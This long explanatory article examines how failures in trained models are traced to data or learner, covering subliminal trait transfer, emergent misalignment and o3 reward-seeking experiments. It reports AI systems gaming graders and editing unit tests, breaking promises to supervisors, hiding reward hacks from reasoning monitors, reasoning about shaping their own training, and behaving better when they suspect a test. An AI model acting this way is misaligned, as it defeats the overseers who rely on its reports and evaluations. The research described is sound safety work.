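Crawford and colleagues use retraining to classify individual adversarial examples. For each network they attack, they train four more with different seeds. If an alteration also changes the other networks' predictions, they attribute its success to features of the data. If not, they call it a bug in the first network. A sizeable share of successful attacks with very small alterations were bugs, while larger alterations mostly used features of the data. An optimiser designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights matter little protected specifically against the bugs, as expected if the learner causes them.

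However, networks that differ only in their seeds share an architecture, so a weakness they have in common could come from that instead of from the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes such a cause. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. An attacker can then disturb one feature by slightly changing many unrelated ones that overlap with it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which has to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes using only 512 numbers. Training wider networks on the same data could help test this explanation, since their features should overlap less.

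### The cost of repeated training

Training 1,000 maze agents takes about 670 GPU hours at 40 minutes each, compared with 40,000 at the original 40 hours each. Comparing two learners on two datasets, with 100 runs per combination, requires 400 training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for frontier models, the most capable AI systems. They warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold if its developers retrained it with a different seed.

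Repeating only the last stage of training takes less compute than repeating all of it. D'Amour and colleagues took a larger image network, pretrained on a huge photograph collection, and fine-tuned it 30 times. Its accuracy still varied about eight times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. For BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, they also repeated the pretraining, running it five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. The models' reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs varied with the seeds for both stages. Repeating only the fine-tuning would have missed the variation that came from pretraining.

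## Language models: separating pretraining from fine-tuning data

Researchers can fine-tune one pretrained language model on several datasets, or several pretrained models on one dataset. The pretrained weights act as the prior in these experiments. They determine how likely each answer is before fine-tuning, and which other behaviours shift when training changes one. Two models can therefore give the same answers before fine-tuning and still learn different things from the same data.

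### A trait hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main experiment, which goes as follows:

1. Give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves owls.
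2. Have the teacher write lists of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to owls.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these lists without the owl prompt.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It now names owls more often than before.

Code and written-out reasoning can transmit traits in the same way, but traits mostly did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

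The effect has a learner-side cause, because changing the student while keeping the numbers the same removes it. The student's weights therefore determine whether a trait can pass. The effect also has a world-side cause, because numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt don't produce it. Numbers from a teacher with a cat prompt can push the student towards cats, so the student has no special leaning towards owls, and the data determine which trait passes.

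Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start with identical weights. If the teacher's weights change slightly and the student then takes one small training step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't go against the direction of the teacher's change.

The core of the proof is short. Let Δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in outputs. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about JΔ. If training minimises squared error with step size η, the student's first step is

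student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

and its component in the teacher's direction is proportional to

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, and this one is positive if the teacher's change affects the number lists at all. The student therefore copies part of the change that made the teacher favour owls. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the two models have the same matrix J because they share their starting weights. If their starting weights differed, the student's own matrix would replace one of the two Js, and the product could have either sign.

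*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the first step from a shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that they do in small networks trained on handwritten digits.

Blank and colleagues looked for the mechanism in larger language models. They found that the owl prompt has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Students never learned preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs from the numbers, and adding the vectors for those animals to Qwen2.5-7B didn't change its stated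 preferences either. Whether a trait can pass therefore depends partly on how the base model already represents it.

The optimiser also affected whether students acquired the trait. Students trained with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, acquired it, while those trained with plain SGD did not, despite reaching a similarly low training loss. Both groups had the same data and starting weights, so this difference comes from the learner.

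### How much teacher and student must share

"The same base model" covers several things: starting weights, pretraining text, the order of that text, and architecture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied them separately. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and fine-tuned the teachers to favour a particular animal. They then measured how much more probability a student gave to that animal than a control student trained on ordinary numbers. The table shows how many students exceeded every control, and by how much the typical successful student exceeded its own control:

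| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing the whole model makes transfer far stronger, but it isn't necessary. Traits even passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, although only 14% of those students exceeded every control. Among OLMo models with different pretraining text, sharing the starting weights gave no clear advantage. These results count against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared starting weights are required. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with plain SGD, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs, so the failure that Blank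 and colleagues found may depend on the training settings.

Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the teacher's lists with random ones drawn at about the same frequencies, the lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5–36% in OLMo. In earlier work on larger models, shuffling the teacher's numbers had nearly eliminated the effect. Ordinary text may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites researchers who found transfer across architectures through natural language. Those researchers suggest that the use of numbers is one reason Cloud and colleagues' attempts mostly failed.

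Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout pretraining, so Tang and colleagues could also pair teachers and students from different stages. Numbers from a teacher at step 85,000 had a larger effect on later students than on a student from the same step. Across 13 sets of such pairs, the product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close the two stages were, explained about 95–98% of the variation in transfer.

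Here the teacher is the source of the data and the student is the learner. Because the two scores multiply, making either model much weaker would remove most of the transfer, as either change did in the earlier table of invented failure rates.

These results are limited because the traits were mostly favourite animals, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. The student may also pick up a trait that isn't exactly the teacher's. In experiments with 30 favourite colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often became more likely to name related colours.

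### Misbehaviour that spreads beyond its topic

The data's connection with the failure is easier to see in emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, recounts the original experiment, published in 2025 by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

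When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The learner was the same, so the failure has a cause in the world. Insecure code alone isn't enough to produce the misalignment, and the apparent reason for writing the code matters.

The same data can affect models differently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that four models from OpenAI and Alibaba all became less aligned after fine-tuning on the insecure code. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found no emergent misalignment in another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B. In the paper's own tests, models that were better aligned to begin with deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. This might only mean that those models are more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

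The odds formula suggests why misbehaviour might spread. If the hypotheses "write insecure code" and "be harmful in every situation" predict the training examples equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, and even 6,000 examples leave the odds where pretraining and earlier fine-tuning put them. The security-course version makes a third hypothesis, "help with a legitimate request", fit the examples well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning reaches broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one topic.

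Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also cause emergent misalignment, as when the examples express unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Zhang and colleagues list a related phenomenon, where narrow behaviour in the training data leads to broader changes. Betley and colleagues named this "weird generalization" in 2025. Misbehaviour can also spread after a model learns to reward hack.

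Nadaf tested whether the link between topics existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. The differences for four unrelated topics, including code, overlapped far more than chance would predict. When Nadaf removed this shared component throughout fine-tuning on bad examples, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared component to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

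This is good evidence that the model could already represent something like recklessness across topics. It is weaker evidence that this representation makes a narrow lesson spread, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The effect of the security-course version also did not replicate in Nadaf's model, which gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on that version, compared with 1.8–5.2% after training on the ordinary insecure code.

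### Predicting the damage in advance

If the prior matters, a model's state before fine-tuning should help predict how it behaves afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They recorded each model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning, then used a simple linear method to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained roughly 20–50% of the variation in harmlessness between questions.

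That figure doesn't measure how much the prior contributes, because the activity also depends on the question, and some questions elicit harmful answers from almost any misaligned model. The unexplained part could come from the fine-tuning data, chance, or patterns that a linear method misses. Zhang and colleagues have separate evidence that the dataset matters. When they fine-tuned the same starting model on different narrow datasets, the pattern of scores across questions differed more than it would if the starting model alone determined the results.

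One comparison used human-written answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange, which ruled out subliminal learning from another language model. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which can overwrite earlier safety training.

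Zhang and colleagues also changed the learner slightly, training on the same data with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave much better alignment at the same or lower training loss. On the larger sets of questions, the differences were at most about five points out of 100. This result rules out only one kind of fix to the learner.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the distance between test questions and training data to predict how harmful a model's answers would be after fine-tuning. They ran both through the model before fine-tuning, averaged its activity on the training prompts, and measured how far its activity on each test question was from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation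 between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always decreased as distance increased.

Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the nearby questions were not simply the ones that already drew harmful answers. But the −0.73 figure overstates how well the method predicts answers to single questions, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from each model's best-performing layer.

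They also rewrote the training examples in a different format while keeping their content. For instance, bad advice about donating blood became a computer function that returned the same advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The learner was unchanged, so the format of the data is a cause of the failure. But format matters only because of how the model generalises, since a learner that responded only to content would have learned the same thing from both versions.

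### Why both explanations can be right

Blaming the data and blaming the prior therefore conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues measured the distance between the data and a question as the base model represents them. Rewriting the data changes their position in that representation, and choosing another base model changes the representation itself. The data explain why one dataset harms a given model more than another dataset does, while the prior explains why a given dataset harms one model more than another.

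Researchers disagree about what the model learns. Li and colleagues reject the popular idea that a misaligned model has taken on a general "evil persona". When they instructed ordinary models to be evil, harmfulness had almost no consistent relationship with distance from the training data. They also took a direction associated with misalignment in the activity of a model trained on insecure code, and removed that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice. If both copies had acquired the same persona, this should have reduced misaligned answers, but they rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

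Nadaf's experiments, by contrast, suggest that code and other topics share a component. The two studies used different models and methods of finding directions. A persona that appears mostly in contexts resembling the training data would fit much of the evidence from both. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes such behaviour in GPT-4.1. When the insecure-code training included an instruction to be malicious, the model misbehaved less on standard tests, but it still misbehaved when a system prompt resembled the training context, for example by telling the model that it writes insecure code.

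This makes the 52.5% reduction harder to interpret. If misbehaviour is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data, rewriting medical advice as code may make the model safer in ordinary conversation but more harmful when it answers programming requests. Li and colleagues measured the reduction with mostly conversational questions, so they could have missed such a change. An engineer who tried this fix would also need to test the model on prompts in the new format.

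### When the right answer is always A

Fine-tuning data can mislead a model even when every example is correct. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a language-model version of CoinRun. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to reward models for choosing the right answer. Solving the problem and choosing A therefore earned the same reward, just as getting the coin and going right had in CoinRun.

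Many models had learned to choose A. On new questions with the answers shuffled, Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and answered 31% of questions correctly. When the researchers trained the same model on the same training questions with the answers shuffled, it answered 82% correctly. Shuffling the training answers therefore removes most of the failure without changing the learner.

Changing the model could also prevent the shortcut. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though A was always the correct answer in their training too. A model that already solves nearly every problem has little reward to gain from a shortcut, which may explain part of the difference. But skill alone doesn't protect a model, as Llama's 82% shows. Mishra and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure susceptibility during training because they can't infer it from a model's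 size or initial accuracy.

The affected models could still do mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, and then answered A. In about 66% of test cases, as judged by another language model, Qwen2.5-3B's reasoning supported the right answer but its choice was wrong.

The tendency to choose A also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 77% of general-knowledge questions, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing 84% of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. If they had tested only the version with killing as option A, the result would have looked like emergent misalignment.

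After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, the same model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A, though other models recovered almost completely on the mathematics questions. Correcting the data before training may work better than correcting them afterwards, because the habit is already in the weights when the later training starts. The general-knowledge test had only 50 questions and the career choice was tested with a single prompt, so these results show that the habit can spread but not how often it does.

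### Building a bad prior deliberately

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) installed a prior by fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Each question had a label, A or B, unrelated to its content. "Alice" answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while "Bob" did the opposite. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

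They then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A but fell from 40% to zero under label B, even though the questions were identical. Training on label B instead made the model answer as Bob and fail under label A.

The reinforcement learning contained no questions with label B, so it never directly rewarded refusing them. The refusals came from the prior, which tied success under one label to refusal under the other. Nothing would have led an ordinary model to treat the labels so differently. The result was similar with larger models and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels.

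In another version, the labels were years and the model had three characters, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The researchers trained the model on questions labelled 2025, then on questions labelled 2026. Each round fixed the refusals for the year it covered, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero. Developers who hope to keep a model safe by regularly training it on recent tasks may therefore find that new data helps only with the situations it covers, if the prior already treats future situations differently.

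Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that such failures are possible, but they don't estimate how often ordinary pretraining produces such a prior. Their characters announce their names, which makes the change easy to follow, but a real model might not contain such distinct characters.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Researchers can also change the prior through the pretraining text and then fine-tune each model in the same way. The experiment by Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens each, and tested them on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

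| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is the fairer test, because Tice and colleagues wrote the added documents around the situations in the first set of questions. In that column, documents about misaligned AI made no difference, while documents about aligned AI reduced the rate from 40% to 6%. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text may have had only a weak tendency either way. Each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, which was too much compute for the researchers to repeat runs with different seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

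A laboratory might get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. One model received the documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of its training before fine-tuning. After the usual fine-tuning, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model given the documents throughout. The documents reduced average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

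However, they did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. A model's usual behaviour and its response to new training are different properties of the prior, and improving the first may leave the second unchanged. A company that plans to fine-tune a well-behaved model on narrow data would therefore learn more from trying that fine-tuning on a small scale and testing the result on unrelated questions than from the model's existing alignment scores.

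## Tests on finished models and observations of deployed ones

Few people who test an AI system can repeat its training. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, or a government institute that tests a new language model, usually gets the finished model and some information about how its developers made it. They can choose the test cases and, with more access, fine-tune the model, examine its internal activity or compare it with copies saved earlier in training.

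### Familiar cases and conflicting cues

In 2018 Zech and colleagues described a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than signs of the disease. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions it alongside CoinRun as a famous case of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

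An ordinary test would miss this. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half the X-rays come from hospital A, where 80% show pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 10% do. A classifier that only recognises the hospital, and answers "pneumonia" for every X-ray from A and none from B, is right 85% of the time. A classifier that ignores the hospital and reads the lungs correctly in 85% of cases gets the same score. Testing on more X-rays from the same two hospitals would make both scores more precise but not tell the classifiers apart.

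A cue-conflict test would tell the two classifiers apart. The evaluator picks cases where the two cues point to different answers, here pneumonia patients from B and healthy patients from A. The first classifier gets all of them wrong, and the second still gets 85% right. The pictures of cats with elephant skin and the choice between a yellow gem and a red line were also cue-conflict tests. The evaluator has to guess which cues matter, and should check that the model can use each cue on its own.

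A cue-conflict test shows what a model relies on, but not why. Suppose diagnosing from the lungs is right 85% of the time at both hospitals. The most accurate classifier for the training distribution then follows the lungs at A but always answers "healthy" at B, where that answer is right 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, yet it misses every pneumonia patient from B, just as the classifier that only recognises hospitals does.

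The model could therefore have missed those patients because of the data alone, or because the learner learns to recognise the hospital more easily than the disease. Only retraining with different data or a different learner could show which explanation is right.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect for the same reason. If a model's grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards exactly what the developers want, then a model that tries to get a high score behaves like one that tries to do what the developers want. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a case where the highest-scoring answer isn't the one the developers want.

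The simplest approach is to describe the conflict in the prompt. In one hand-picked example, Højmark and colleagues asked a late training version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, while a block of metadata showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model ignored the request in order to satisfy the grader. But capable models may recognise such prompts as tests. In another example, a model's answer looked loyal to the user, but the model had sided with users because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

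The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning and left the grader out of the prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a coding habit with two equally good versions, such as putting text in single or double quotation marks.
2. Use a language model to write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, set in a world where the grader rewards single quotes. Write about as many in which another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants double quotes.
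3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on all these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotes.

The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate when the other authority wants them

The gap is positive if a model follows the grader and negative if it follows the other authority. The documents describe only what each authority wants, not how AI systems behave, so a model can't produce a gap by imitating behaviour it has read about.

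An earlier version of the method, which used documents about one authority at a time, failed because models trained to please different authorities all shifted by about the same amount, whichever authority the documents described. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was taught that EU law preferred a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Giving two authorities opposite preferences removes this ambiguity.

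To check the final version, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each copy had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b had leaned further towards the grader on every set, so the method still detected the direction of the change.

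### Results from o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against one another in all six pairings. Testing each pair in both directions with three coding habits took 36 fine-tuned copies of each version.

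Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late versions, while the gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but on tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the researchers put the probability that the grader had gained relative to users at only 17%.

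They also tested something more serious than quotation marks. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of each version learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
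|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers usually report gaps in log odds, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't go much lower or higher. On that scale, this gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

Before this fine-tuning, the late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. Teaching it that the grader favored finished tasks therefore changed little, while teaching it that the grader favored honesty made it keep its promise most of the time. This is the expected result if the model already assumed that its grader mainly favored finished tasks. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

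A later version might just remember the documents better. When the researchers asked directly, all four versions recalled the documents about equally well, but the late version mentioned them more often in its reasoning during tasks. So the researchers repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled at least one of the two preferences in its reasoning and didn't mix them up. The average gap still grew, but on the ten sets of tasks they had added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's answers.

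This check does not settle the matter, because an answer counted even if the model recalled only the grader's preference, as the late version did in one published example. The late version may therefore have followed the grader partly because it recalled the grader more easily, and not only because it gave more weight to the grader's approval. Both causes would produce the same behaviour, but they could respond differently to further training.

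The method has other limits. Most of the tasks were short, and the evidence of growth comes from a single training run. The researchers had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, so if another model showed no gap, it would be unclear whether the model or the recipe was responsible. More capable models might also notice that someone had implanted their beliefs. The gap also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, which is the difference between other reward-seekers and schemers.

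### What a comparison of stages can show

Testing only the late version would have shown that it followed the grader, but not when it started to. All four versions have the same architecture and pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the same documents, so whatever made the late version more responsive to the grader happened during the reinforcement learning between the two saved versions.

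But this comparison, like Zhang and colleagues' estimates of what each stage contributed, does not separate the effects of a stage's tasks and rewards from those of its optimiser. To find out whether hackable rewards or the model's starting tendencies were responsible, developers could repeat the later training from the early version with rewards that are harder to hack, or keep the rewards and change the starting weights.

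Højmark and colleagues came closer to such an experiment with two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks that rewarded passing the unit tests. The models were gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which is made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Both learned to edit the tests. On short Python problems, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi.

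Both models learned to hack, so the difference may come from their starting weights. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may mean less to a model from another company. Redwood also thought that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly. The researchers compared each hacker only with its original model, so the results don't show whether the same amount of reinforcement learning with a sound reward would have had a similar effect. Training a third copy that way would help separate the effect of the faulty reward from that of reinforcement learning in general.

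### Looking inside a model and back through its training

Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can look for reward-seeking that the model never writes about. Højmark and colleagues summarise two results from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple classifiers trained on internal activity showed that the model represented easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and this difference grew over training.

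A classifier of this kind shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Anthropic's researchers therefore also pushed Fable 5's activity away from its representation of the grader. Fable 5 then behaved differently and earned less reward in training environments, so the representation does affect the model's behaviour. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and the researchers saw no large increase in misbehaviour.

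Like a cue-conflict test, this experiment shows what a model uses now but not where the model got it. The model could have learned the idea of a grader in pretraining, and reinforcement learning could have only strengthened its influence. Repeating the experiment on saved copies from each stage of training would show when the representation began to affect behaviour.

Researchers can also trace a behaviour back through training. OpenAI did this after noticing that the released o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment. Its researchers ran alignment tests on earlier versions and found that such remarks had increased from 2% to 20.6% of cases during the capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model hadn't trained on alignment tests in that stage, so something else in the stage must have encouraged the remarks, but the comparison doesn't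 show which tasks or rewards did.

Tracing a behaviour to particular training examples is harder. Searching the data for suspicious text can miss the cause, since a model can acquire a liking for owls from lists of numbers. Researchers who suspect certain data can instead add them to a model's training and see whether the behaviour appears. According to Højmark and colleagues, Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with documents about what reward models prefer, and models trained on them began to behave in the preferred ways. Such an experiment shows that the data are enough to produce the behaviour, but another model with the same behaviour may have learned it from something else.

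### Observations from 2026

When a model misbehaves in a realistic test or in use, an investigator may have only a transcript. Researchers at Anthropic who study such incidents note that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. To tell which happened, they look at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs. They treat its written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect the real cause of the behaviour.

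Across many cases, *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success earned points. This counts against the idea that the model games tasks by following a crude rule, but it doesn't explain how the model came to take graders into account.

In October 2026, Google published a case in which it had the unusual advantage of knowing what had gone wrong in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The affected run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became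 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of silent hacks grew faster than their share of the total. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many, while hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

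Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and in that run the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. This is strong evidence that the silence had a world-side cause, since it did not appear when the reward put no pressure on the reasoning. The comparison does not explain why the model hacked more, which could have happened without the accident. Without the second run, an outsider who read only the reasoning might reasonably have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

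In the same month, Apollo Research reported a case with no known cause. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes behavior noticed in transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model sometimes considered how its actions might shape future models, reasoning, for instance, that a misaligned action might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

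Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. A deceptively aligned model would need it in order to protect its goals from training. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could reason the same way.

Their best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning. It could also have come from pretraining text about AI systems that try to influence their own training, or from fine-tuning on another model's answers. Saved versions of GLM-5.3 could help narrow this down. If the habit were already common before reinforcement learning began, that stage could at most have strengthened it. If it appeared only later, the pretraining text might still have made it easier to learn.

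### Models that suspect a test

All these tests become less informative if the model can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 20.6% of the evaluators' cases, they will measure a misbehaviour rate of about 16%. If it suspects one in 90% of them, they will measure 2%. Like the marks of a particular hospital, signs of a test are then a cue that is present in the evaluators' cases and missing once the model is deployed.

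Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a rough correction, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. It may also be wrong about what the test rewards. OpenAI studies metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. Metagaming became more common during o3's capabilities training, yet in many alignment tests the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high. A model that reasons about its grader may conclude that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means.

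Small changes to a test can affect how much a model thinks about being tested. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a model answered questions after learning that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Over the course of training, it reasoned increasingly about the evaluation. This increase did not occur when the researchers reversed the rule so that a score below the threshold would block deployment. An evaluator who tried only one version could easily mistake the effect of the incentive for a general trait of the model.

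Later safety training makes the results harder to interpret. In a test where o3 could falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing about oversight while still taking it into account. OpenAI is working on ways to tell these explanations apart. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

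Transcripts from real use avoid some of these problems, because the evaluator has not designed the situation. OpenAI checked samples of its own traffic and confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The two rates aren't comparable, because they come from different models and count different things. The model did not show in any of the confirmed cases that it knew it was in real use. Both rates are far below those in the alignment tests, but the tests put models in situations that may be rare in ordinary traffic, and the counts again miss anything a model doesn't write down.

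### What outsiders would need to know

Outsiders could attribute failures more reliably if developers gave them copies of the model saved after pretraining, after fine-tuning and at several points during reinforcement learning, and let them fine-tune those copies. The o3 experiment required both for the reinforcement-learning stage, and OpenAI's own staff did most of the training. In July 2026, Apollo Research called for independent assessments of training runs to become standard. Højmark and Newman also urge developers to publicly disclose any update-aware reasoning they find during training.

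Developers would have to describe the data in enough detail for someone to check a suspected cause. Current disclosure can fall well short. The *Google Transparency Report*, an assessment by Stanford University's research centre CRFM, gives Google a point for naming the program that collects web pages and explaining how website owners can opt out. That information helps the owners, but nobody could use it to find out why a model reasons about its grader, and a list of data sources would not reveal the accident in Google's run. An investigator would need to search the training text for a topic, and to know which tasks the reinforcement learning used, how the graders scored them and when the rules changed.

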